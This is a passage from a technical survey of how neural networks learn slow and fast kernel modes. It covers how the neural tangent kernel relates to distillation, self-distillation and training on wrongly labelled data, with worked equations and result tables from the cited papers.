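The first term has frequency 1, and the second takes the same value at opposite points of the circle. A wave such as cos(3θ) changes sign between opposite points, so no sum of these terms can produce it, and the network cannot learn it despite its low frequency. When Basri and colleagues adjusted only the output weights of a network without bias terms to fit 51 points from this wave, the network matched the points using even frequencies but was badly wrong between them.

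Arora and colleagues' network also had no bias terms. This may matter little for ordinary images. Their pixel values are never negative, so no two images are opposite each other on the sphere, and the network never has to give opposite inputs different labels.

### Alignment between task and kernel

We can measure how well a task suits a kernel. Write the target function as a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, with weights aᵢ and the largest eigenvalues first. The share of the target in the first k modes is

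C(k) = (a₁² + … + aₖ²) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

If C(k) rises quickly, the task is well aligned with the kernel. For random labels on a finite training set, C(k) rises linearly, as k/n.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan used this decomposition to predict test error in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). They varied the number of training examples instead of the training time, and found that wide networks learn slower and slower modes as the training set grows. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization* (2021) developed this into a general theory in which C(k) determines how well a kernel suits a task.

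According to their theory, a network trained to convergence on P examples recovers, on average, a fraction

Pλᵢ / (Pλᵢ + κ)

of the signal in mode i. The number κ is the same for every mode and depends on the whole set of eigenvalues and on P. This is the filter of ridge regression with a penalty of κ/P, even though the network may have no explicit penalty and may have fitted every training label. A small training set therefore leaves the slow modes of the true function unlearned, much as a short training time does. Well-aligned tasks need fewer examples because little of the target is in those modes.

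Alignment depends on both the task and the kernel. The parity function aligns poorly with kernels that favour low frequencies, so wide networks described by such kernels need a very large number of examples to learn it. The good alignment for images is an empirical finding about how people have divided photographs and digits into classes.

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) prove a similar result for wide networks with many layers but no activation functions. Whatever the labels, these networks learn fastest along the principal components of the inputs, which are the directions of greatest variation. They fit true labels faster than random ones only if the classes differ along those directions, as they often do in natural images.

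This also helps explain why separately trained networks learn photographs in nearly the same order. When Hacohen and Weinshall rescaled the inputs to have equal variation in every direction, which removes this bias, the networks' orders still agreed, but less closely. They suggest that the principal components control the start of training and that other factors gradually take over.

### When the kernel changes

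The proofs require networks far wider than those used in practice. In the theorem of Arora and colleagues, the required width grows as the seventh power of the number of examples. For 10,000 images, that factor alone is 10²⁸, while the networks in their experiments had 10,000 hidden units. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why its predictions worked so well in those experiments.

The linear equation also depends on squared error. With cross-entropy and two classes, the outputs follow

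u ← u + ηK(y − p)

where each y is now 0 or 1, and p is the list of probabilities that the network gives to class 1. Since p is a curved function of u, the modes no longer evolve separately, even if K is fixed. To reduce the loss to zero, the outputs also have to grow without limit, which eventually takes the parameters far from where they started.

The most serious limit is that useful networks often learn new features, and K changes when they do. Researchers call training with a nearly fixed kernel "lazy". A small example shows how the order of learning can change outside this regime. Suppose each input feature reaches the output through two weights in a row, so its overall coefficient is m = w₁w₂. The features are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1, and s is the correct value of m for a given feature. If the two weights start small and equal, very small steps of gradient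 descent give

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

The factor 2m is this feature's eigenvalue, which grows as the network learns the feature. Starting from m = 0.001, a feature with s = 1 is half learned at about time 3.5, and one with s = 0.1 at about time 23. With a fixed kernel, both would be half learned at the same time, because the features have equal variance.

So the strength of a pattern in the labels can affect how fast a network learns it. In this example, Hanada is right that networks first learn whatever reduces the loss most. Noise spread thinly over many features also has only a small effect on each, which is a second reason networks learn it slowly. Hacohen and Weinshall note that Saxe and colleagues had found that the learning order in two-layer linear networks depends on the labels, in an analysis that assumed the inputs vary equally in all directions.

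Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, measured a changing kernel instead of assuming a fixed one. They trained five models to solve Poisson's equation on 128 grid points. Each model took a forcing (the right-hand side of the equation) and returned the solution. Each learned from two kinds of forcing, one smooth and one with equal strength at every frequency. They trained the models with Adam and calculated the kernel near the end of training, including Adam's adjustments to the step sizes.

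In eight of the ten cases, the loss stopped improving before the model had fully learned the task, and most of the remaining error lay along kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. So in these experiments, small eigenvalues still corresponded to slow learning when the kernel wasn't fixed, as long as they were calculated from the current kernel.

The connection between slow learning and high frequency was less reliable. In the ordinary fully connected networks, the eigenvectors were no more like sine waves than random vectors are. Beyond the lowest frequencies, the remaining error was about equal at every frequency. The true solutions were much weaker at high frequencies, so the error there was larger relative to the solution. A plot of relative error would therefore look like spectral bias, even though, beyond the lowest frequencies, the network did not learn higher frequencies more slowly.

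The projection experiments by Xu and colleagues also measured relative error, on labels that were strongest at low frequencies, so an error spread evenly over frequencies could explain part of their result. Such an error cannot explain the experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues made the high-frequency waves stronger and the network still learned them last.

Ainslie and colleagues trace the slow eigenvectors to several causes, including the data. A single-layer linear model learns each frequency at a speed equal to the variance of the forcing at that frequency. It therefore learns low frequencies first when the forcing is smooth, and learns all frequencies at the same speed when the forcing has equal variance at each one. A deep linear network trained on this equal-variance forcing reached the limit of numerical precision, but nonlinear networks still had slow directions, so the data were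 not the only cause.

In the nonlinear fully connected network, the slow directions came from interactions between examples. With equal forcing, about 60% of the squared error lay in the slowest directions, but almost none did when Ainslie and colleagues removed the kernel terms that link one example to another. This fits the gradient explanation, in which speed depends on how the examples' gradients combine.

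These experiments used a single equation and drew new, correctly solved examples at every step. They show that slow modes still exist when the kernel changes, but they don't test whether those modes would contain the noise in a fixed training set with wrong labels.

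## Anisotropic information retrieval: distillation explained by early stopping, 2019

In October 2019 Dong and colleagues applied the kernel theory to distillation, a training method whose benefits nobody could fully explain. They argued that distillation works because the teacher network stops training early, and they used the same idea to build an algorithm for learning from data with wrong labels.

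### Dark knowledge and the converged teacher

In distillation, a student network trains on the outputs of a teacher network that has already learned the task. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015 as a way to compress large networks into small ones. The teacher gives each class k a score sₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

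Raising the temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The student usually learns from a mixture of these probabilities and the original labels.

A label identifies the animal in a photograph only as a husky. The teacher's probabilities may also show that it looks more like a wolf than a truck, and Hinton and colleagues called this extra information dark knowledge. In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues reported that a student could outperform a teacher with the same architecture and training data, which was harder to explain. This variant of distillation is now known as self-distillation.

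Dong and colleagues started from the fact that an overparameterised teacher trained to convergence reproduces its training labels exactly, giving probability 1 to the labelled class and 0 to every other class. These "one-hot" outputs give the student no information beyond the labels. Any dark knowledge must therefore come from a teacher whose training stopped earlier, when it had fitted the informative components of the labels and little of the noise.

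The argument holds exactly for squared error, but it has exceptions. With cross-entropy, a network's probabilities approach 0 and 1 without reaching them, and a high temperature can recover the differences between them. Suppose the scores for husky, wolf and truck are 20, 10 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are almost exactly one-hot, but at T = 10 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The argument also covers only the teacher's own training examples, because the labels do not determine its outputs on other inputs. A weight penalty can also keep a teacher from fitting its labels exactly, however long it trains.

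To test the idea, Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained it for 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 epochs and used each version to teach a five-layer convolutional network. The teacher did not overfit with longer training, yet the student did best with the 80-epoch teacher. This is one pairing of teacher and student, and the result would look the same if short training helped for some other reason. (The appendix also gives the student ten outputs, which does not fit a task with 100 classes.)

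### Measuring informative content

Dong and colleagues defined the top few eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel as informative, and relied on earlier studies for evidence that these components, which the network learns fastest, are useful. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, with two of the ten classes as positive and the other eight as negative. For batches of 128 test images, they calculated the share of the label vector that lies along the top five eigenvectors. This share fell as they increased the proportion of corrupted labels from 10% to 50%.

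This fall is almost automatic. If the clean labels have a share s of their squared length in the top five eigenvectors, flipping each label with probability p changes the expected share to

(1 − 2p)² s + 4p(1 − p) · 5/128

The share therefore falls for any five patterns that account for more than 5/128, or about 4%, of the clean labels' squared length. A single pattern that is the same for every image could be enough here. With four-fifths of the labels at −1 and the rest at +1, such a constant pattern accounts for 36% of the squared length, and Jacot and colleagues had found that the top eigenvector for MNIST digits was almost constant. The measured share would then fall even if the other four eigenvectors were unrelated to the content of the images.

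### The self-distillation algorithm

The algorithm uses one network and one training run. At each step t, it replaces the label yᵢ with a mixture of the label and the network's current prediction:

ŷᵢ = αₜ yᵢ + (1 − αₜ) h(f(xᵢ))

The function h sharpens the prediction, for example by rounding it to the nearest class. The weight αₜ on the label decreases as the network becomes more reliable. The algorithm treats ŷᵢ as a constant when it calculates the gradient.

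The sharpening is essential. Without it, and with squared error, the gap between the target and the output would be

ŷᵢ − f(xᵢ) = αₜ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

which is the ordinary training error multiplied by αₜ. The algorithm would then be gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate. If the αₜ added up to a finite total, training would end where an ordinary run would be after a finite time, which is just early stopping. If they did not, the network would go on to fit the wrong labels.

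With sharpening, the wrong labels lose their influence. In the earlier example of eight photographs, the network at first gave the mislabelled third photograph an output of +0.75, although its label was −1. Rounding turns +0.75 into +1, so the target becomes 1 − 2αₜ, which is −0.2 when αₜ is 0.6 and +0.4 when αₜ is 0.3. The targets for the other seven photographs stay the same because the rounded predictions already match their labels.

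This only works if αₜ falls after the network has learned the true pattern but before it has fitted the wrong labels. If αₜ falls too early, the algorithm reinforces early mistakes, and if it falls too late, the algorithm preserves the wrong labels. Structured noise is a particular danger because, if the network learns it early, the algorithm would reinforce it.

### What the theorem proves

Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the algorithm makes a network's outputs converge to the true labels of its training examples. Their proof builds on a theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, in which a network stopped early classifies every training example correctly despite label noise. The new result does not require early stopping, and it shows that the outputs approach +1 or −1 rather than only having the right sign.

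The theorem assumes that the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size. All the inputs in a cluster have the same true label, +1 or −1, and in every cluster fewer than half of the given labels are wrong. The network has one very wide hidden layer with a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and only the hidden layer trains. Each training step uses the whole dataset and squared error.

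The proof has two stages:

1. Replace each input with the centre of its cluster. The network must then give the same output to everything in a cluster, so the best it can do at first is approach the average label there. If at most a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, this average has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 − 2ρ. The weight αₜ stays close to 1 until all the outputs have the correct sign and are large enough for h to turn them into exactly +1 or −1.
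2. Now let αₜ decrease slowly. The sharpened predictions equal the true labels, so the targets slide towards the true labels and the outputs follow without changing sign. Once αₜ is tiny, the given labels hardly matter, and the remaining error shrinks to zero. The real inputs are close enough to their cluster centres for the same argument to apply to them.

The theorem's conditions are extreme. For 10,000 images in ten equal clusters with a quarter of the labels wrong, αₜ can fall by at most about one two-millionth per step, so its decline takes about two million steps. The required width grows as n³ times the fourth power of that number of steps, which is more than 10³⁷ hidden units, ignoring constant factors. By the same estimate, images in a cluster must differ by less than a billionth of their length.

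In effect, each cluster contains copies of a single image, and a majority vote over its labels would also recover the true labels. The theorem shows that the algorithm works in this favourable case, but does not explain its performance on photographs. Dong and colleagues expect outputs further from zero to generalise better, but the theorem does not bound test error.

### Results on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels

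Dong and colleagues trained a shake-shake network, a type of residual network, for 600 epochs with cross-entropy loss. They added symmetric noise to the labels and averaged the final test accuracy over three runs. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of four other methods. Co-teaching uses two networks that select training examples for each other, D2L restricts the complexity of the network's internal representations, WAT uses a form of adversarial training, and GCE changes the loss function.

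| Method | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 90.12% | 86.19% | 80.87% | – | – |
| D2L | 91.29% | 86.64% | 73.12% | – | – |
| WAT | 91.88% | 89.12% | 84.55% | – | – |
| GCE | – | 89.70% | 87.62% | 82.70% | 67.92% |
| Self-distillation | 94.31% | 93.75% | 90.82% | 86.72% | 73.91% |

Self-distillation has the highest accuracy at every noise level, as it did on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. But it was already about 2.4 points ahead of the nearest method on clean labels, so part of its lead probably comes from a better network or training recipe.

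The loss of accuracy as noise increases is a fairer measure. Between clean labels and 40% noise, self-distillation lost 3.5 points, compared with 7.3 for WAT, 9.3 for Co-teaching and 18.2 for D2L. It had no clear advantage over GCE, as both methods lost 7.0 points between 20% and 60% noise. The table also lacks the comparison suggested by the paper's title, which is with the same network trained on the noisy labels and stopped early. A plot of training at 40% noise shows only that ordinary training overfits and self-distillation does not.

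The experiments also depart from the theorem, in which αₜ goes to zero. In the experiments, 1 − αₜ was the network's accuracy on the current batch times a fixed multiplier. At 40% noise, a network that classified every image correctly would agree with about 64% of the noisy labels. The multiplier was 1, so αₜ, the weight on those labels, would still be about 0.36.

The authors adjusted this multiplier to the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 they used 1 for noise rates up to 40% and 1.5 above that, and on Fashion MNIST it rose from 0.6 to 1.6. The noise rate is often unknown, and choosing the multiplier without it would probably require a validation set, which the method was meant to avoid.

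Dong and colleagues also argue that self-distillation does more than early stopping, because over the first 1,500 steps its targets usually had a larger share in the top five eigenvectors than the original labels did. However, the targets contain the network's own predictions, which lie mostly along the top eigenvectors early in training whether or not those predictions are correct.

### Early-stopped teachers elsewhere

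Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, tested early-stopped teachers independently and on a larger scale. They began by observing that more accurate teachers often teach worse. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a small 16-layer student had an error of 8.75% without a teacher. The table shows its error with four teachers from the DenseNet family of convolutional networks.

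| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error, 200 epochs | Student's error | Teacher's error, 50 epochs | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 million | 5.42% | 8.35% | 6.82% | 8.05% |
| 0.77 million | 4.97% | 8.30% | 6.62% | 7.92% |
| 2.73 million | 4.67% | 8.37% | 5.67% | 7.85% |
| 3.02 million | 4.27% | 8.76% | 5.44% | 8.02% |

Shortening the teachers' training made every teacher less accurate and every student more accurate. After full training, the largest teacher did not help its student. Stopping too early can also hurt the student. With another teacher, cutting teacher training from 200 epochs to 65 lowered the student's error from 7.68% to 7.50%, but cutting it to 35 raised the error to 8.09%. Cho and Hariharan shortened the learning-rate schedule to match each teacher's training time, rather than taking snapshots from a long run.

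On ImageNet, stopping distillation early reduced the student's error more than stopping the teacher's training early. An 18-layer student had an error of 30.24% when trained without a teacher and 30.95% when distilled from a fully trained 50-layer teacher. When distillation stopped partway through and the student finished training on the labels alone, its error fell to 29.35%. Using a teacher trained for only 35 epochs lowered it to 29.05%.

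Cho and Hariharan rejected the explanation that confident teachers teach badly because their outputs resemble one-hot labels. If that were the cause, a higher temperature should help, but raising it from 4 to 20 on ImageNet did not fix the problem for students that imitated fully trained teachers throughout training. They concluded that a small student lacks the capacity to copy a large teacher, and that a briefly trained teacher has learned a simpler function that the student can match.

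Neither explanation fits all of their results. For students that stopped imitating partway, the higher temperature narrowed the advantage of the 35-epoch teacher from 0.30 points to 0.11, as the one-hot explanation predicts, although differences this small could be chance. The capacity explanation predicts that students will have more trouble copying larger teachers. One student's disagreement with its teacher did rise from 6.3% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 test images as the teacher became wider, but on the training images it was about 1.7% for both the narrowest and the widest teacher. The experiments firmly support early-stopped teachers as a practical method, but they don't establish why the method works.

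### Repeated self-distillation is not early stopping

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied self-distillation in kernel regression, where they could calculate its effect on each mode. They fit the smoothest function whose mean squared training error is at most a tolerance ε, which is equivalent to kernel ridge regression with a penalty c chosen to meet the tolerance. One fit keeps a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) of mode i in its targets. In self-distillation, the predictions become the targets for the next fit, so the fractions from successive fits multiply.

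The three modes from the earlier example, with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, show how this differs from a larger penalty or a shorter run:

| Procedure | Fast mode fitted | Middle mode fitted | Slow mode fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ridge fit, penalty 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Two fits (one round of self-distillation) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Four fits (three rounds) | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.00007 |
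| One ridge fit, penalty 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| Gradient descent, stopped at step 6 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.030 |

One ridge fit keeps ten times as much of the fast mode as of the slow one. After two fits the ratio is 100, and after four it is 10,000. A single ridge fit or an early-stopped run cannot push the ratio above 100, the ratio of the eigenvalues, however strong the penalty or short the run. Repeated self-distillation can therefore remove slow modes almost completely, leaving what Mobahi and colleagues call a sparser set of basis functions. It also shrinks the fast modes, which early stopping leaves mostly intact.

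The shrinkage eventually destroys the solution. In their version, the tolerance ε stays the same while the targets get smaller. Once the average squared target falls below ε, a function that is zero everywhere meets the tolerance, and all later rounds return it. Mobahi and colleagues proved that this cannot happen for at least

(‖y‖/√(nε) − 1)/κ

rounds, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The guarantee is weak when the eigenvalues are spread out. With labels of +1 and −1 and κ = 100, it promises a single round only if ε is below about 0.0001. In their own example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the first rounds improved the fit, later ones made it too flat, and the solution collapsed after four fits.

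They saw a similar rise and fall in neural networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy improved over the first rounds of self-distillation and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped. They also trained new networks, stopping each one when its training loss matched that of a self-distilled network. The two groups had different test accuracies, so self-distillation was not equivalent to early stopping.

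The kernel analysis is still consistent with Dong and colleagues' view that distillation does not help when the teacher interpolates the labels. If ε is exactly zero, the first fit reproduces the labels and every later round returns the same function. Distillation changes the fit only when the teacher leaves some error, and it does so in a way that no single stopping time can reproduce.

In Mobahi and colleagues' version the student never sees the original labels again. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, kept the labels in every round, with weight α on the labels and 1 − α on the previous predictions. If a = λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) is the fraction that one fit keeps and b is the fraction fitted so far, each round replaces b with

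a((1 − α)b + α)

As the number of rounds grows, b converges to λᵢ/(λᵢ + c/α), the value for an ordinary ridge fit with the penalty divided by α, so the solution no longer collapses. In the table, a penalty of 0.05 and a weight of one-third on the labels would eventually lead to the row for a single fit with penalty 0.15. Dong and colleagues' algorithm instead avoids collapse by rounding the predictions, which restores them to full size at each step.

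### Distillation as an adjustable filter, 2024–2026

More recent work lets the weights take any value, including negative ones. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, analysed one round in which the teacher's predictions have weight ξ and the labels have weight 1 − ξ. In each mode, the student fits

a − ξa(1 − a)

As the penalty c rises, a falls at the rate a(1 − a)/c. Mixing in the teacher's predictions therefore moves the fit in the same direction as a slightly larger penalty would, and giving them a negative weight moves it in the direction of a smaller penalty.

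This explains their main result. Let R be the teacher's prediction error, R′ its rate of change with the penalty, and D the average squared difference between the teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions. The student's error is then

R + ξcR′ + ξ²D

and the best weight is ξ = −cR′/(2D). Whenever a change in the penalty would alter the teacher's error, the best student beats the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is too small, ξ is positive. If the penalty is too large, ξ is negative, so the student moves away from the teacher's predictions. At the best penalty R′ is zero, and a student with the same penalty gains nothing.

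In this setting, much of what looks like dark knowledge is a correction for a badly chosen penalty, but distillation sometimes helps even when the penalty is well chosen. When Dang and colleagues compared the best student over all penalties with the best ridge fit, the student did better on two of four real datasets.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) showed in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* that each extra round of self-distillation adds one adjustable number to the filter. If the data matrix has r distinct nonzero singular values, r rounds are enough to match the best such filter. On standard regression datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced the error by up to 47%.

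Pareek and colleagues proved that, in the most favourable cases, r rounds of distillation leave an error above the unavoidable noise that is smaller than the best ridge fit's by a factor close to r. In these cases the whole signal lies along the top eigenvector, which is an extreme form of the assumption that fast components are the informative ones. The proven gain over a single round is much smaller because the bound includes a constant of about 1/500, so it shows an advantage only when r exceeds about 500.

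*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for data that vary strongly in s directions and evenly in all the others. Apart from some special cases, self-distillation needs exactly s rounds to reach the lowest prediction error that any filter of the eigenvalues can give. The paper does not explain why anyone should prefer self-distillation to fitting the filter directly. Because the weights are so free, self-distillation could fit a slow mode and suppress a fast one, but finding the weights that do so would require labelled data.

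In the results so far, the student reuses the teacher's training inputs. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, considered a student that has only new, unlabelled inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. Such a student can do much worse than its teacher, but a correctly weighted combination of their predictions beats the teacher for almost every pair of ridge penalties. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine that weight, so the method needs a small labelled sample.

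A student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's systematic errors. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) studied kernel regression with a biased teacher, where the student and teacher see different distributions of inputs. They proved that a student that copies its teacher can then keep a fixed amount of error however much data it has. Their alternative repeatedly fits the teacher to the student's remaining errors and uses the result to correct the student. Signal that the teacher misses in one round stays in those errors, so later rounds can recover it. With suitable tuning, the method's error falls at the best possible rate as data grow. An early-stopped teacher has this kind of bias because it omits the signal in the slow modes.

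## Training on wrong labels: guarantees, methods and limits, 2019–2026

The self-distillation algorithm of Dong and colleagues is one of many methods that exploit the early phase of training, before a network fits the wrong labels. Their proof uses a theorem from *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), which also explains why ordinary gradient descent can recover the true labels if stopped early.

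### Why a few steps recover the true labels

The setting is similar to that of Dong and colleagues, with K tight clusters of inputs, one true label per cluster and a wide network with one hidden layer. Each input is a vector of length 1 within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. A class can contain several clusters. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. An adversary may then change up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster.

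Nearly identical inputs have nearly identical gradients. The Jacobian J, whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), therefore has nearly identical rows within each cluster, and its rank is about K however many examples there are. The kernel matrix JJᵀ/n has K large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors are roughly constant within each cluster, and its other eigenvalues are tiny.

Let ỹ be the true labels and y the given ones. Li and colleagues split the training error into two parts:

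y − f = (ỹ − f) + (y − ỹ)

The first part is nearly constant within each cluster, so it lies in the fast modes. The second part is the label corruption, which varies within clusters and lies mostly in the slow modes.

Suppose a cluster contains ten photographs whose true label is +1, but two of them are labeled −1. The corruption is −2 for those two and 0 for the others, so it averages −0.4. The constant part of the corruption, −0.4 for every photograph, makes up 20% of its squared length, the same as the share of wrong labels. The network learns this part early, so its output approaches 0.6 instead of 1 but still has the right sign. The other 80% lies in modes that the network learns slowly.

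Under the theorem, the network gives the true label to every training example, and to any new input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, after a number of steps at most roughly proportional to K. The required width depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples. The theorem also requires ρ to be at most δ/8. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, up to a quarter of the labels can be wrong. With ten classes and evenly spaced labels, the limit would be only one in 36, because the proof places the classes along a line.

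To see whether photographs have this structure, Li and colleagues calculated J for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The kernel's eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of these values, so by the linear equation the network would learn the remaining patterns at least 100 times more slowly than the fastest.

Li and colleagues also proved that fitting a wrong label requires the weights to move far. Suppose two inputs are at most ε₀ apart and their given labels differ by at least δ. At its random starting point, the network gives them almost the same output. Moving the weights by a distance D changes the difference between the outputs by at most about Dε₀, so fitting both labels requires D to be at least about δ/ε₀, ignoring constants. For labels of +1 and −1 and inputs 0.01 apart, this minimum is about 200.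 The early-stopped network's weights only need to move a distance of order √K if the cluster centres are well separated. Li and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the distance from the initial weights as an alternative to early stopping.

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on 50,000 MNIST digits. They redrew some of the labels uniformly from the ten classes, so about a tenth of the redrawn labels stayed correct. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted nearly all the given labels and predicted poorly on test data. When they stopped training early, its predictions matched the true labels on about 100% of the training examples, even with half the labels redrawn and about 45% of all labels wrong. This is far more noise than the theorem allows, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and Li and colleagues say the effect is weaker on richer data.

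### Keeping the examples with small losses

A network that predicts the true labels has a high loss on wrongly labelled examples. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the given label's probability, so it is 0.1 if the label is "cat" and 3.9 if it is "dog". Small-loss selection trains on all the examples for a while, then treats those with low losses as correctly labelled.

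The two networks in Co-teaching select examples for each other in this way. DivideMix also uses two networks, but fits a mixture of two distributions to the losses. It then treats the high-loss examples as unlabelled images and still trains on them through semi-supervised learning.

How well the losses for correct and wrong labels separate depends on the amount and kind of noise. When Li and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and stopped early, the losses formed two nearly separate groups with 30% random corruption, but overlapped more with 50%. Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, found that the kind of noise can matter more than the amount. On 100 classes of shrunken ImageNet photographs, the losses overlapped more with 50% noise concentrated on classes that trained networks tend to confuse than with 80%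 uniform noise. Their remedy is to train for 40 epochs, then replace all the labels with the network's predictions and check which of the original labels still fit.

Small-loss selection also favours easy examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, point out that the network has nearly fitted these examples already, so their gradients are small and learning slows. The selected examples may also be too similar to each other to help the network much on new data.

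*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples by the history of the network's predictions instead of a single loss. For both a lightly and a heavily altered copy of each image, it keeps four running averages of the predictions, from oldest to most recent. An example counts as clean if the loss falls from each average to the next for both copies and the predictions for the two copies agree throughout. If the losses fall but the predictions sometimes disagree, the method treats it as a boundary example and uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. It ignores the labels of all other examples and only trains the network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of them.

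Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise that depended on the image. With 40% noise, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 68.03%. Training on the clean group alone raised it to 92.45%, and using all three groups raised it to 96.09%. Most of the gain came from ignoring suspect labels. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 95.94%, and it was slightly ahead of ChronoSelect on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise.

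The paper also includes a theorem that the effect of prediction errors on the running averages shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This cannot be true in general, because if every prediction is off by the same amount, so is their average.

### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues keep all the examples and change the gradient instead. With cross-entropy, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives every example a probability of 0.9 for its true class. For that class, p − y is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the label is correct and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 if it is wrong, so the error term for a wrongly labelled example is nine times as large in magnitude.

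At the start of training, when all the predicted probabilities are near 0.5, every label contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correct majority determines its direction. Once the model gives the true classes a probability of 0.9, one wrong label in ten is enough to balance the other nine. Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier goes through this sequence when trained on two classes of random points with slightly fewer dimensions than examples. The classifier at first gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points, but it eventually memorises all the wrong labels.

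Their method, early-learning regularisation (ELR), gives each example a target tᵢ, which is a running average of the network's past predictions. It adds this term to the loss:

(λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ · tᵢ)

The term is lowest when the current prediction is confident and agrees with the target. It changes each example's contribution from p − y to p − y + λg. If the targets in the two-class example also give 0.9 to the true class, g is −0.4 for that class. With λ = 1, the contributions become −0.5 for a correct label and +0.5 for a wrong one, so their effects are equal and opposite. With λ = 3, they are −1.3 and −0.3, so even a wrongly labelled example moves the network's prediction towards the true class.

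The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer network. "Best alternative" is the best of four other methods that change only the loss or the labels. The last row uses noise that swaps similar classes.

| Noise | Cross-entropy | Best alternative | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.98% | 89.83% | 91.16% |
| 40% symmetric | 81.88% | 87.13% | 89.15% |
| 60% symmetric | 74.14% | 82.81% | 86.12% |
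| 80% symmetric | 53.82% | 68.12% | 73.86% |
| 40% between similar classes | 80.11% | 83.55% | 90.12% |

Accuracy also depends on the training recipe. At 80% label noise, changing the learning-rate schedule raised ELR's accuracy to 80.69%, a larger gain than ELR's lead over the best alternative method.

The benefit was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites. Its labels come from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of them are wrong. Accuracy rose from 69.10% to 72.87%. The network had already trained on ImageNet, which may account for part of the difference.

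### Choosing when to stop without clean labels

Some large networks predict well without early stopping, but for the rest someone has to choose a stopping time, usually without any labels known to be correct. If the noise is symmetric, a validation set with noisy labels is enough. Suppose the noise changes a fraction ε of the labels to one of the other K − 1 classes at random. A network with accuracy a on the true labels then agrees with a fraction

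a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

of the noisy ones. This rises with a as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. Apart from sampling error, the network that agrees most with the noisy validation labels is therefore also the most accurate. With structured noise this can fail, because a network that has learned the annotators' mistakes also agrees with the same mistakes in the validation set.

Forouzesh and colleagues measure memorisation without validation labels. During training, they repeatedly take a small batch of images, give them random labels and train a copy of the network on the batch for one step. They record how much the loss on that batch falls and average these falls over training to get the network's "susceptibility". The more a network has memorised, the more readily it fits new random labels. Across many architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at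 0.884 with the fraction of wrong training labels that the network reproduced.

They then selected the networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These had an average test accuracy of 76.15%, compared with 77.93% for networks selected using the true labels. They report that the method also works on datasets with real annotation errors. They used the method to choose among already trained networks, but the same two measurements could help choose among checkpoints from a single run.

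### Human errors depend on the image

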